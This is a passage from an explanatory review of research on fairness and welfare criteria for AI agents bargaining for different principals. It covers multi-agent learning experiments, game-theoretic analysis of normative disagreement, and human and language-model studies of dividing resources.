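| Trained on the sum, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on a fairness criterion | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total reward but barely helped the worst crop. An adjustment can only reweight what an agent already does, so it can do little for a crop the agent has learned to ignore. Training on the fairness criterion raised the worst crop's reward to 52 but lowered the total by about 31 per cent. This gain was unreliable, since the same kind of training with A2C, another standard algorithm, left the worst crop at zero.

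### A federation that agents may decline to join

In these experiments, one controller serves every party. Agents with different principals have to learn separately, each pursuing its own reward. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for such agents to balance self-interest, average reward and equality without forcing any of them to take part.

Each agent trains its own policy on its own reward. A central "federation" trains two more policies, one to raise the agents' average reward and one to reduce the differences between their rewards. It sends the parameters of both (the numbers that determine how a policy behaves) to every agent. During learning, each agent is penalized more the further its parameters move from the federation's. Agents that join also send their parameters back, and the federation averages them into its own policy. In a second version,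 agents exchange parameters within small groups, without a federation.

The method avoids the problem of long-run totals by measuring equality at every step, as the squared difference between each agent's reward and the average, but it therefore counts turn-taking as unequal. When the agents take turns on the cluster, each principal's payoff is 4 away from the average in every round, so the penalty is 16 per round, although both principals end up with about the same total. Dong and colleagues gave the average reward a weight of 1 and equality a weight of 0.1. If we add up the three aims with these weights, turn-taking scores 4 + 4 − 1.6 = 6.4 per round and mutual cooperation scores 3 + 3 = 6. If the weight on equality were above 0.125, mutual cooperation would score higher, even though it is worse for both principals.

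The researchers tested the method in two standard simulated dilemmas, with three and with five agents. In Cleanup, agents have to spend time on a public good that benefits everyone. In Harvest, they share a resource that runs down if they take too much. Both versions of the method produced higher total rewards than the alternatives in the main comparison, which included training agents on the average reward or on the minimum. Rewards were also about as equal as under an earlier method in which every agent had to join. The agents trained directly on the minimum failed to learn an effective policy in either game. This is some evidence that a criterion can be attractive as a standard but work poorly as a training signal. When the worst-off agent's reward stays low whatever the others do, the minimum gives them little to learn from.

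The results were weaker in three simpler tasks about sharing resources. Purely self-interested agents earned about as much in total as those in the voluntary federation. When only half the agents joined, the total was lower than under compulsory membership. In a scheduling task with a single resource, agents trained on the average reward and agents trained with an established fairness method both shared the resource more equally than the federation did.

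In all three tasks, agents that stayed out of the federation earned less than those that joined. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the method respects self-interest. But they compared members with non-members of the same population, and an agent deciding whether to leave needs to know what it would earn if it left while the others stayed. A non-member that learned to exploit the members' restraint might do very well. The researchers call for a measure of how exposed members are to exploitation, and for tests in which agents can join and leave during training.

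## What happens when agents apply different criteria

Agents that each follow a defensible criterion can do worse than agents that share a mediocre one. In the running example, if agent 1 maximises the sum and agent 2 is egalitarian, agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays S, and both principals get nothing. The result is the same if the agents swap criteria, although each then aims for the outcome that the other agent's principal prefers. Stastny and colleagues call such a conflict normative disagreement.

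The table adds agents that maximise the product by following a shared fair coin.

| | Agent 2: sum | Agent 2: egalitarian | Agent 2: product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: sum | (4,1) | (0,0) | (2,0.5) |
| Agent 1: egalitarian | (0,0) | (2,2) | (1,1) |
| Agent 1: product | (2,0.5) | (1,1) | (3,1.5) |

Whenever the two agents use different criteria, both principals would gain if either agent switched to the other's criterion. For someone who judges outcomes by the sum of payoffs, the result is worth 5 if both agents maximize that sum, 4 if both use the egalitarian criterion, and 0 if only one does.

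A developer who can't coordinate with others should therefore consider what the others' agents are likely to do. If the other agent plays B with probability p and S otherwise, playing B gives the two principals expected payoffs of (4p, p), and playing S gives each of them 2(1 − p).

| Developer's own criterion | B is the better choice if p is above |
|---|---|
| Sum | 44% |
| Product | 50% |
| Minimum | 67% |

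Even a convinced egalitarian should build an agent that plays B if more than two-thirds of the agents it will meet do so. The argument is weaker where a mismatch does little harm, or where the same party loses out in every deal under the common criterion.

### Training agents separately

Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents run into this problem. They used four repeated games.

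| Game | How it works | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent cooperates or defects | yes | no |
| Running example | Each agent plays B or S | no | yes |
| Coin Game | Any coin on a grid gives its collector 1, but costs the other player 2 if it has that player's colour | yes | no |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | The players must collect "cooperation coins" together, which benefits one of them more; each can collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour alone | yes | yes |

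The agents were trained with two algorithms. The first, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), adjusts an agent's behaviour partly according to how the change will affect what the other agent learns. It has no explicit welfare criterion. The second is a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat algorithm that accepts any welfare function. The agent learns one policy that maximises this function and another that punishes its partner, and switches to the second when it detects that its partner has defected.

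The researchers paired agents from the same training run (self-play) and agents from different runs (cross-play). Cross-play resembles two companies' agents meeting after deployment. They scored each pair by how far it got from the disagreement point towards the best possible result on a welfare function, using whichever function gave the higher score. With the sum and the minimum, for example, B and S would both score 1, a mismatch would score 0, and the fair coin would score 0.9, because its total is 4.5 out of a possible 5.

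In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same criterion and sharply between agents with different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs for the tit-for-tat agents in the running example. Its "inequity-averse" agents maximise the sum of the two parties' rewards minus a penalty for gaps between their recent rewards.

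| Pair | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum, same training run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same or different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mismatched agents never recovered because neither treated the mismatch as defection. An agent that plays S against B gains nothing, so its partner had nothing to punish and kept playing B.

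LOLA agents from different training runs coordinated poorly, even though no one had given them a welfare criterion. Pairs from the same run settled on B, on S or on alternating between them, and averaged payoffs of (2.69, 1.34). Pairs from different runs averaged (1.30, 0.70), about what two agents would get by randomising independently. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithm and still produce incompatible agents by chance.

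In the asymmetric Coin Game, the damage depended on which agent applied which criterion. The table shows the scores for tit-for-tat agents. "Either" means a flexible agent that accepts both criteria.

| | Other agent: sum | Other agent: inequity-averse | Other agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent: sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| One agent: inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One agent: either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

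One mismatched pairing scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92, higher than two agents that both maximised the sum. A likely explanation is that conflict arises only when the agent that benefits less from the cooperation coins is inequity-averse. That agent takes disagreement coins to even out the rewards, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial criterion. When the criteria are swapped, the favoured agent would tolerate its partner taking disagreement coins, but the partner has no incentive to take them.

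Some of the evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. In the running example, the researchers trained agents on the sum but discarded those that learned to play S. In the asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian behaviour, so the researchers applied the label "utilitarian" to the runs that came slightly closer to the largest sum. Unsurprisingly, these agents did little worse with "egalitarian" partners. The sharp drop in that game therefore comes mainly from the tit-for-tat agents, in one of the two possible mismatches.

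### Checking before punishing

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable criteria instead of one. They call such agents norm-adaptive. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts with one criterion from its set, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If its partner's behaviour fits a different criterion, the agent draws again from its own set.
3. If the behaviour is defection, the agent punishes it as before.

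Suppose two flexible agents in the running example redraw after every mismatch, choosing B or S with equal probability. On average, they mismatch once before they match, and they are equally likely to settle on either outcome. Over many rounds, their expected payoffs per round approach (3, 1.5). In the asymmetric Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

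In the running example, cooperation failed only when the agents accepted no criterion in common. If one agent accepts only the sum and the other accepts only the egalitarian criterion, they have no shared criterion to switch to, however well they understand each other.

The second step is also difficult. To recognise another criterion, an agent has to know what that criterion recommends, which requires knowing the other party's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assumed that the agents knew these, and they concede that this may be unrealistic. Even with perfect knowledge of the payoffs, an agent could not always tell which criterion the other was applying. In the running example, agent 2 would play S whether it was egalitarian or simply wanted the most for principal 2.

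### Why flexibility can be exploited

In their draft, Stastny and colleagues also let agents announce which criteria they accept and then choose at random from those they share. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game between insistent and flexible agents. An agent that accepts only the criterion favouring its own principal gains when its partner accepts both, but if both agents accept only their own side's criterion, they get nothing. If the agents cared only about choosing the same criterion, they would lose nothing by accepting every one.

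An agent can exploit flexibility without refusing any criterion. If agent 1 chooses B 90 per cent of the time when it redraws, and agent 2 still chooses evenly between B and S, they still lose one round on average but settle on B 90 per cent of the time. If agent 2 responds by choosing S 90 per cent of the time, they again settle on B and S equally often, but lose between four and five rounds on average. Agents that agree on a set of criteria can therefore still bargain over how to choose from it.

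Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between robustness and exploitability is unavoidable. Suppose both agents normally play B, which gives principal 2 a payoff of 1. If agent 1 switched to S whenever agent 2 insisted on it, principal 2 would get 2 from insisting, so B would no longer be an equilibrium. To keep B an equilibrium, agent 1 must make sure that insisting gets principal 2 no more than 1. It could do so by giving way in half the rounds, for payoffs of (1,1). Both principals would then do better than if the agents never matched, but worse than if they always matched on S.

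They also make the stronger claim that a mismatch never gives a party more than it would get under either criterion. This does not hold in general. If agent 1 playing S against B gave payoffs of (3,0), both matches would still be equilibria, but principal 1 would get more from that mismatch than from a match on S.

Harsh punishment makes normative disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that agents can follow their criteria perfectly with partners of the same kind and still punish partners of another kind forever. In the running example, agent 1 punishes by playing B, which limits principal 2's payoff to 1, and agent 2 punishes by playing S, which limits principal 1's payoff to 2. If both punish at once, their actions mismatch in every round.

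*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies how agents can be guaranteed a minimum payoff without sharing a criterion. The agents are computer programs that can read one another's code and renegotiate when their first choices clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs about one another, each does best to accept renegotiation that gives it at least the lowest payoff it would receive across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the running example, these minimum payoffs are (2,1) instead of (0,0).

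The floor also makes insistence safer. If Agent 2 insists, Agent 1 gets 2 whether it holds out for B or gives way, and if Agent 2 gives way, Agent 1 still gets 4 by holding out. Agent 2 is in a similar position. If both therefore always insist, they get (2,1), a total of 3. Without the floor, the total averages 4 in the equilibrium where each agent insists a third of the time. The floor helps most if developers would have built insistent agents anyway.

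### Searching for a criterion that works

Agents that meet the same partner many times could instead learn which criterion to use. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves, but both get −100 if neither does. An agent that expects its opponent to make the best reply to whatever it does will go straight, because the opponent's best reply is then to swerve. The paper shows that LOLA and several related algorithms approximate this reasoning, so two agents that use them can crash.

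In a "welfare equilibrium", each agent assumes that the other will reply selfishly, but chooses the strategy that maximises some welfare function under that assumption. Levi and colleagues know of no function that gives good results in every game. Maximising the smaller payoff avoids the crash in Chicken, but it does not distinguish between the two matches in the standard Bach or Stravinsky game, because both have the same smaller payoff. Minimising the gap between the payoffs instead leads both agents to randomise independently in that game. If the matches are worth (3,2) and (2,3), each agent then averages only 1.2, less than the 2 it would get from its less favoured match. In a third game, maximising the smaller payoff again works better for both agents.

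The Welfare Function Search algorithm plays repeated episodes against the same opponent and tries three aims: maximising its own reward, raising the smaller of the two agents' payoffs, and making the payoffs equal. It favours whichever aim has earned it the most. In Chicken, against a simple learner that ignored its own influence on others, the algorithm settled on maximising its own reward and got the best result for itself. Against a copy of itself, it switched to a mixture of the other two aims, and the agents avoided the crash.

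This gives a loyal agent a reason to adopt a welfare criterion, but only when its opponent can't be pressured into conceding. The search also needs many fresh starts against the same opponent. Two agents negotiating a single contract get only one, and a mismatch may end the talks.

### When sharing a criterion is not enough

Agents that agree on a criterion can still choose different outcomes. A game can have many equilibria, and agents that each play their part in a different one can do very badly. This is called the equilibrium selection problem. A criterion narrows the choice but can leave ties. In the standard Bach or Stravinsky game, both matching outcomes have a total payoff of 5, so two agents that maximise the sum can still choose different concerts. On the shared computer cluster, two agents can agree to take turns and still both take the capacity in the first round.

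Agents that apply the same criterion can still fail to coordinate if they have different information. Suppose both agents in the running example maximise the sum, but S is worth 3.5 to principal 2 and only agent 2 knows this. Agent 1 calculates totals of 5 for B and 4 for S, so it plays B. Agent 2 calculates 5 and 5.5, so it plays S. A useful standard would therefore need a way to estimate payoffs as well as a rule for breaking ties. Developers could agree on these in advance for the encounters where failure would do the most harm, without coordinating every detail of their agents.

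### Little evidence from language models

Few published studies test normative disagreement between language-model agents. The closest experiments contrast fairness with self-interest, or give only one agent a criterion.

In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, negotiated how to divide road space between autonomous and human-driven vehicles. They had five rounds to make claims that totaled no more than the whole road. The researchers told each agent either to get as much as possible or to seek a fair division, and ran 135 negotiations for each combination of instructions.

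| Instructions | Negotiations that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| Both agents self-interested | 32% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 55% |
| Only the autonomous vehicles' agent fair | 84% |
| Both agents fair | 99% |

As in the asymmetric Coin Game, the outcome depended on which side had which aim. Without background information on traffic and safety, agreement rose from 55 to 70 per cent when only the human drivers' agent was fair. With the information, that agent argued that human drivers need larger safety gaps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it took fairness to mean meeting different needs rather than giving up space. So two developers could both tell their agents to "be fair" and still give them different criteria. Pairs of fair agents also left road space unused more often. Only 73 per cent of their negotiations ended in an agreement that used most of the road, while nearly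 all of the few agreements between self-interested agents did.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents debate how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. They gave one agent an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory, while the other had no framework or favoured certain demographic groups. They chose a problem on which the frameworks recommend different allocations. It would suit a test of normative disagreement, but they did not give the two agents rival frameworks. They found that agents did not consistently optimise for their assigned framework. If that is common, two agents with the same stated criterion could still disagree.

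Models from different developers differ in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, without assigning them a welfare criterion. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive generations. An agent that adapts well to one version of a model may therefore be badly prepared for the next.

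When models had to divide a sum with a model from another developer, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, so most demands were compatible. This is only mildly reassuring, because such games are symmetric and have an obvious even split. Even copies of one model don't always coordinate when each player prefers a different matching outcome. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, but Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

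### Standardise or adapt

The running example shows which facts would decide between a common criterion and flexible agents. Suppose a share x of agents insist on their own principal's favourite outcome, while the rest either all maximise the sum or are all flexible. Suppose also that flexible agents take no time to adapt. Under the common criterion, an insistent agent 1 changes nothing, because its favourite outcome, B, also maximises the sum. An insistent agent 2 causes a mismatch, so the average total is 5(1 − x). With flexible agents, talks fail only when both agents insist, so the average total is 4.5(1 − x²).

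| Share of insistent agents | Others maximise the sum | Others are flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| 11% | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| 33% | 3.33 | 4.00 |

The common criterion gives the larger total if fewer than one agent in nine is insistent. But principal 2 does better with flexible agents in every row, so comparing the two systems by their totals already favours the sum as a welfare criterion.

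The share of insistent agents will probably also differ between the two systems. If everyone else maximises the sum, agent 2 gets its principal 0 instead of 1 by insisting on S. Among flexible agents, insisting benefits the principal, and in the mixed equilibrium described earlier a third of agents insist. If developers choose insistence because it benefits their principals, standardising on the sum gives a total of 5, compared with 4 for flexibility. If insistence instead comes from training accidents, outdated models or developers who never joined the standard, its share could be similar in both systems, and flexibility then gives the larger total if more than one in nine agents insist.

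An experiment could measure this by having several developers' agents play asymmetric games under each system, with each agent estimating the other side's payoffs. Developers would need to be able to replace their agents between rounds, because a single round would measure how often agents clash by accident but not whether developers learn to exploit flexible ones. The researchers would also have to report each party's payoffs separately, so that the result did not depend on the welfare criterion used to score outcomes.

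## How people and language models divide between others

Developers who want a common criterion could look for one that people already use when they divide resources between strangers. The person dividing has no payoff at stake, so their choice is better evidence about fairness than a bargainer's demand. Researchers have studied such choices in people and, more recently, in language models.

### Three groups and three proposals

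The health scenarios of Moore and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the sum and the product. American adults picked the "best compromise" from three proposals. The proposals offered the three groups the cheaper medical visits described earlier, shorter waits, shorter journeys or extra years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bars whose area matched the sum, boxes whose volume matched the product, or both.

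| | Numbers only | With charts (range over three versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules disagree: chose the product's proposal | 116 of 216 | 145–165 of 216 |
| Rules disagree: chose the sum's proposal | 37 of 216 | 24–38 of 216 |
| Rules disagree: chose the third proposal | 63 of 216 | 25–34 of 216 |
| Rules agree: chose the proposal that both favour | 56 of 132 | 85–100 of 132 |

People preferred the proposal that was best under the product rule to the one that was best under the sum rule by about three to one without a chart, and by between four and seven to one with a chart. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, only 42 per cent chose the proposal that was best under both rules, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

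This is strong evidence against adding up the benefits, but weaker evidence for multiplying them. Every benefit in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, so the two rules can conflict only as in the earlier example, where (1,101,101) has the higher sum and (51,51,51) has the higher product. The proposal with the higher product was therefore always the equal one, which is also the best for the worst-off group. Participants who simply wanted equality, or who followed leximin, would have made the same choice. By choosing the equal proposal, participants did give up another 50 for each of two groups.

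A second set of scenarios used random benefits between 1 and 101, so the product could also conflict with the minimum. For example, the product ranks (20,90,90) above (30,30,30), and the minimum ranks them the other way. Moore and colleagues report that people again preferred the product's proposals to the sum's, and strongly preferred them to the minimum's. Another test used a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum. People preferred the product's proposal wherever the two rules disagreed, however large the penalty was.

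Utilitarians can again reply that benefits diminish, since the numbers measured days, dollars and years rather than welfare. The product's success also depends on the starting point. Suppose each group already had 100 and participants considered totals instead of improvements. The product would then favour the unequal proposal, at about 4.1 million for (101,201,201) against 3.4 million for (151,151,151). Moore and colleagues measured improvements from zero and did not test whether people's choices change with what the groups already have.

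In practice the two rules often agree. When Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, the rules conflicted in 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent of the random scenarios.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. When the rules disagreed, it chose the proposal favoured by the product rule even more often than people did. But when the rules agreed, in scenarios built from the benefits 1, 51 and 101, it did no better than chance at finding the favoured proposal unless the prompt described only the steps for calculating the product. With random benefits, it beat chance under every prompt. A model that consistently multiplied the benefits would have found the favoured proposal in both kinds of scenario. GPT-4 may instead have been drawn to proposals that gave every group the same number.

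### An average with a floor

Older experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer point to a different rule. The experiments recreated Rawls's original position in a laboratory. Each group had to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members knew which income class they would belong to, and the principle then affected their pay. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

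A group could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, or the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a cap on the gap between the richest and the poorest. Most groups chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, although Rawls had argued that people in this position would.

Suppose there are three possible societies. The lowest and average incomes are 15 and 20 in the first, 12 and 26 in the second, and 4 and 30 in the third. Maximising the lowest income selects the first society, and maximising the average selects the third. Maximising the average with no income below 10 selects the second.

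Unlike the people in Moore and colleagues' study, these participants had a stake in the result. Like Harsanyi's observer, they were impartial only because they did not know whose place they would take. They may therefore have chosen a floor to insure themselves against a bad draw, rather than because they thought society owed it to the poor.

An average with a floor would explain many of the choices in both experiments. In the health scenarios, any floor above 1 and up to 51 rules out the proposal that maximizes the sum and leaves the equal one. But the principle is incomplete until someone sets the floor. In the running example, the floor of 1.5 considered earlier selects the fair coin, but a floor of 1 selects B and a floor of 2 selects S. The parties would have to settle their original disagreement to agree on a floor.

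A choice between two proposals can test whether people have a floor in mind or something closer to the product. If the proposals are worth (60, 60, 200) and (100, 100, 100), both meet a floor of 50, so someone with that floor would choose the first because its total is 320 rather than 300. Someone maximising the product would choose the second.

Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of language-model agents. The agents also favoured an average with a floor, and their groups agreed on it much more uniformly than human groups. The results varied with the underlying model and the language used to describe each agent's persona. Because the original experiment is famous, the agents may partly have been repeating a result from their training data.

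### Equality at everyone's expense

In a 2007 questionnaire study, the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people to divide items fairly. In eight of the ten problems, the respondent was an outsider who would receive nothing. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reproduces the answers and compares them with those of four models.

The simplest problem has two people and three items. The first person values the items at 49, 46 and 5, and the second values them at 47, 48 and 5. If each gets their favourite, the payoffs are (49,48), and the third item can go to either of them. Yet 70 per cent of respondents threw the third item away, and only 23 per cent gave it to the second person, for payoffs of (49,53).

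Discarding the item violates Pareto-optimality, one of the two requirements that nearly all sides in the theoretical debate accept. Respondents went further in a problem with three people and four items, valued as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

| Who gets what | Payoffs | Which rule selects it | Respondents |
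|---|---|---|---|
| 1: item 4; 2: items 1 and 2; 3: item 3 | (45,45,45) | Equal payoffs | 33% |
| 1: item 1; 2: items 2 and 3; 3: item 4 | (48,60,52) | Product and leximin | 28% |
| The same, with item 2 thrown away | (48,40,52) | None of these rules | 18% |
| 1: item 1; 2: item 2; 3: items 3 and 4 | (48,20,97) | Sum | 18% at most |

The most common answer gave all three people less than the second most common answer did. Some respondents may have missed the better division, because there are 256 ways to hand out or discard four items. This can't explain the answers to the two-person problem, where respondents must have seen the item they were throwing away. Across all ten problems, 31 per cent of people's answers minimised inequality, 12 per cent maximised the sum, and 46 per cent were Pareto-optimal.

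Differences in wording may explain part of the conflict between these experiments. Herreiner and Puppe asked for the fairest division, and many people seem to take "fair" to mean equal. Moore and colleagues asked for the best compromise, which invites people to consider how much each group would gain. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked participants to choose a principle that would then apply to them. A person could consider (45,45,45) the fairest division and still recommend adopting (48,60,52).

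### Envy and its relaxations

Another reason to discard the third item is to prevent envy. A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle above their own. When the payoffs are (49,48), neither person envies the other. If the second person also gets the third item, the first person values the second person's bundle at 46 + 5 = 51 and their own at only 49.

Envy-freeness and equality are different requirements. In the equal division of the four items, person 3 gets item 3, which they value at 45, but they value person 1's item at 52, so person 3 envies person 1. In the division worth (48,60,52), the payoffs are unequal but nobody envies anyone.

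Some problems have no envy-free division that hands out every item, as when two people want a single painting. Researchers therefore also use weaker standards, which the table applies to the division worth (49,53).

| Standard | What it requires | Does (49,53) meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | Nobody values another's bundle above their own | No, because 51 is more than 49 |
| Envy-free up to one item | Removing some single item from the other bundle would end the envy | Yes, because 46 is less than 49 |
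| Proportional | Each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own estimate | No, because 49 is less than 50 |
| Maximin share | Each gets at least what they could guarantee by sorting the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst | Yes, because the best they could guarantee is 49 |

Each person applies these standards using only their own values, so the standards don't require comparing one person's values with another's. The Nash product shares this advantage. Maximising it also always gives a division that is Pareto-optimal and envy-free up to one item, provided that everyone can get something they value and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

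### Generating a division and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna gave Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in the first half of 2024. They asked each model 100 times per problem for the fairest division. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard, and an answer can meet several.

| | Smallest inequality | Envy-free | Highest minimum | Largest sum | Pareto-optimal |
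|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31 | 44 | 34 | 12 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 41 | 33 | 24 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 51 | 24 | 17 | 54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 26 | 14 | 36 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 39 | 14 | 17 | 40 |

The models produced the most equal division much less often than people did, and usually only when it was also envy-free. In the problem with four items, GPT-4o returned the equal division once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude most often returned (48,60,52), which is better for everyone than the equal division.

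The models also made little use of money to reduce inequality. In one problem, handing out three items can produce payoffs of 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money left to distribute. Giving the money to the person with 40 makes everyone equal. Fifty-five per cent of the human respondents found this solution, but GPT-4o found it in only 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent. Claude and Llama never found it.

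Two of the models behaved very differently when they could choose from a list of four or five divisions. GPT-4o chose the equal division in more than 60 per cent of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70 per cent of its answers to four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. Gemini most often chose the division with the largest total.

Hosseini and Khanna base their explanation on the models' written reasoning. The models tended to hand out items one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly. In the four-item problem, giving every item to whoever values it most leads to (48,20,97), the largest sum. This method always maximises the sum when a bundle's value is the sum of its parts, so a model can do so without comparing totals. To find the equal division without a list of options, it has to consider all the bundles together and reject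 several matches that look good on their own.

When the researchers told each model exactly which standard to meet, the results supported this explanation. The table gives the average success rate over four problems.

| | Equal payoffs | Highest minimum | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 48% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 62% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2% | 12% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 27% | 71% |

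The models rarely produced equal payoffs even when instructed to, so their failure to equalize payoffs when the prompt said only "fairest" is weak evidence that they did not value equality. The lists are more informative, and they suggest that GPT-4o and Claude genuinely differ from Gemini and Llama.

Hosseini and Khanna accurately describe the models' choices from the lists as closer to human preferences, but this closer match is not clearly an improvement. One list offered two people payoffs of (35,35), (45,40), (45,65), (80,40) or (65,25). GPT-4o and Claude mostly chose (35,35), although three of the other options are better for both people. A developer who trained an allocator to match such answers would train it to waste resources.

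The wording of the request affected models' answers too. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" division, or just for a division, instead of the fairest one, all four models usually maximised the sum. Changing the order of the people and items, which has no bearing on fairness, also changed some models' most common answer.

### Asking for fairness and stating a formula

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a larger test with thousands of computer-generated problems, typically with 5 people and 15 items. Some people valued the items more overall than others did, which increases the conflict between maximizing the sum and dividing evenly. The prompt asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, for a fair division without defining fairness.

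The researchers measured each division's total as a percentage of the largest possible sum. They measured fairness mainly by how close a division came to being envy-free up to one item. If someone values their own bundle at 35 and another person's at 100 even without its best item, the division scores at most 35 per cent on this measure.

| | Share of the largest sum | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|
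| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm's total value was 6 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, measured as a share of the largest possible total, but it removed all envy beyond a single item. As the researchers increased the differences between people's overall values, the models' totals stayed high while the fairness measure fell. The results changed little whether the prompt described objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams.

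Cookson and colleagues conclude that the models valued collective welfare more than an even division, but a habit of giving each item to whoever values it most would produce the same pattern. The habit would also explain why Claude and Gemini reached higher totals when the prompt listed everyone's values item by item, which makes it easy to see who values each item most. The output format may also have contributed, since the prompt told the models to return only the assignments, without reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that when they required a fixed format from the start, several models gave more items to whoever valued them most.

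When there were exactly as many items as people, the models were more likely to give everyone the same number of items, even when this lowered the total. A rule of thumb about equal numbers explains this better than a commitment to maximizing the total.

Cookson and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards divisions that are envy-free up to one item. A prompt that defined this standard and called it a form of fairness produced fairer divisions than the original prompt, but the fairness measure still fell as people's overall values diverged. When another prompt stated the same condition as a mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or dividing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini met it much more consistently, but Claude still favoured the highest total value.

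The researchers attribute this to the word "fair", which leads a model to mix other notions of fairness with the stated condition. A formula gives it a single goal. This would also explain why naming a criterion has so little effect. An earlier version of the study, *Don't Try This at Home* by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, included prompts asking for the largest product or sum, and these changed the models' divisions only slightly.

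But a formula helps only if the model can find a division that satisfies it. Letting people take turns picking their favourite remaining item produces a division that is envy-free up to one item. Equalising payoffs can require searching through a huge number of divisions. With 5 people and 15 items, there are about 30 billion possibilities. This difference may explain why stating a goal precisely worked better for Cookson and colleagues than for Hosseini and Khanna.

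When the payoffs are known, ordinary software is a simpler way to allocate. It can maximise the sum, the minimum or the product in problems of this size, and it applies the same rule every time. Cookson and colleagues suggest using a language model to interpret people's descriptions of what they want, for example to notice that two items are useful only together, and then using a conventional algorithm to divide the items.

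### Whether the models are utilitarian

Researchers often describe allocations like these as utilitarian. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Tencent, uses the label for most of the 20 models tested, which were released between March and September 2025. In the study, a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models that differ in ability and cost. A recipient earns a commission for each task it receives, and the mayor can reassign a task that a recipient fails to complete.

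The prompt tells the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently". Shi and colleagues measure efficiency as completed tasks divided by computing cost. They measure fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient gets, so an equal split scores 1. The overall score is fairness times efficiency. The table compares three of the models with simple rules the researchers also tested.

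| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
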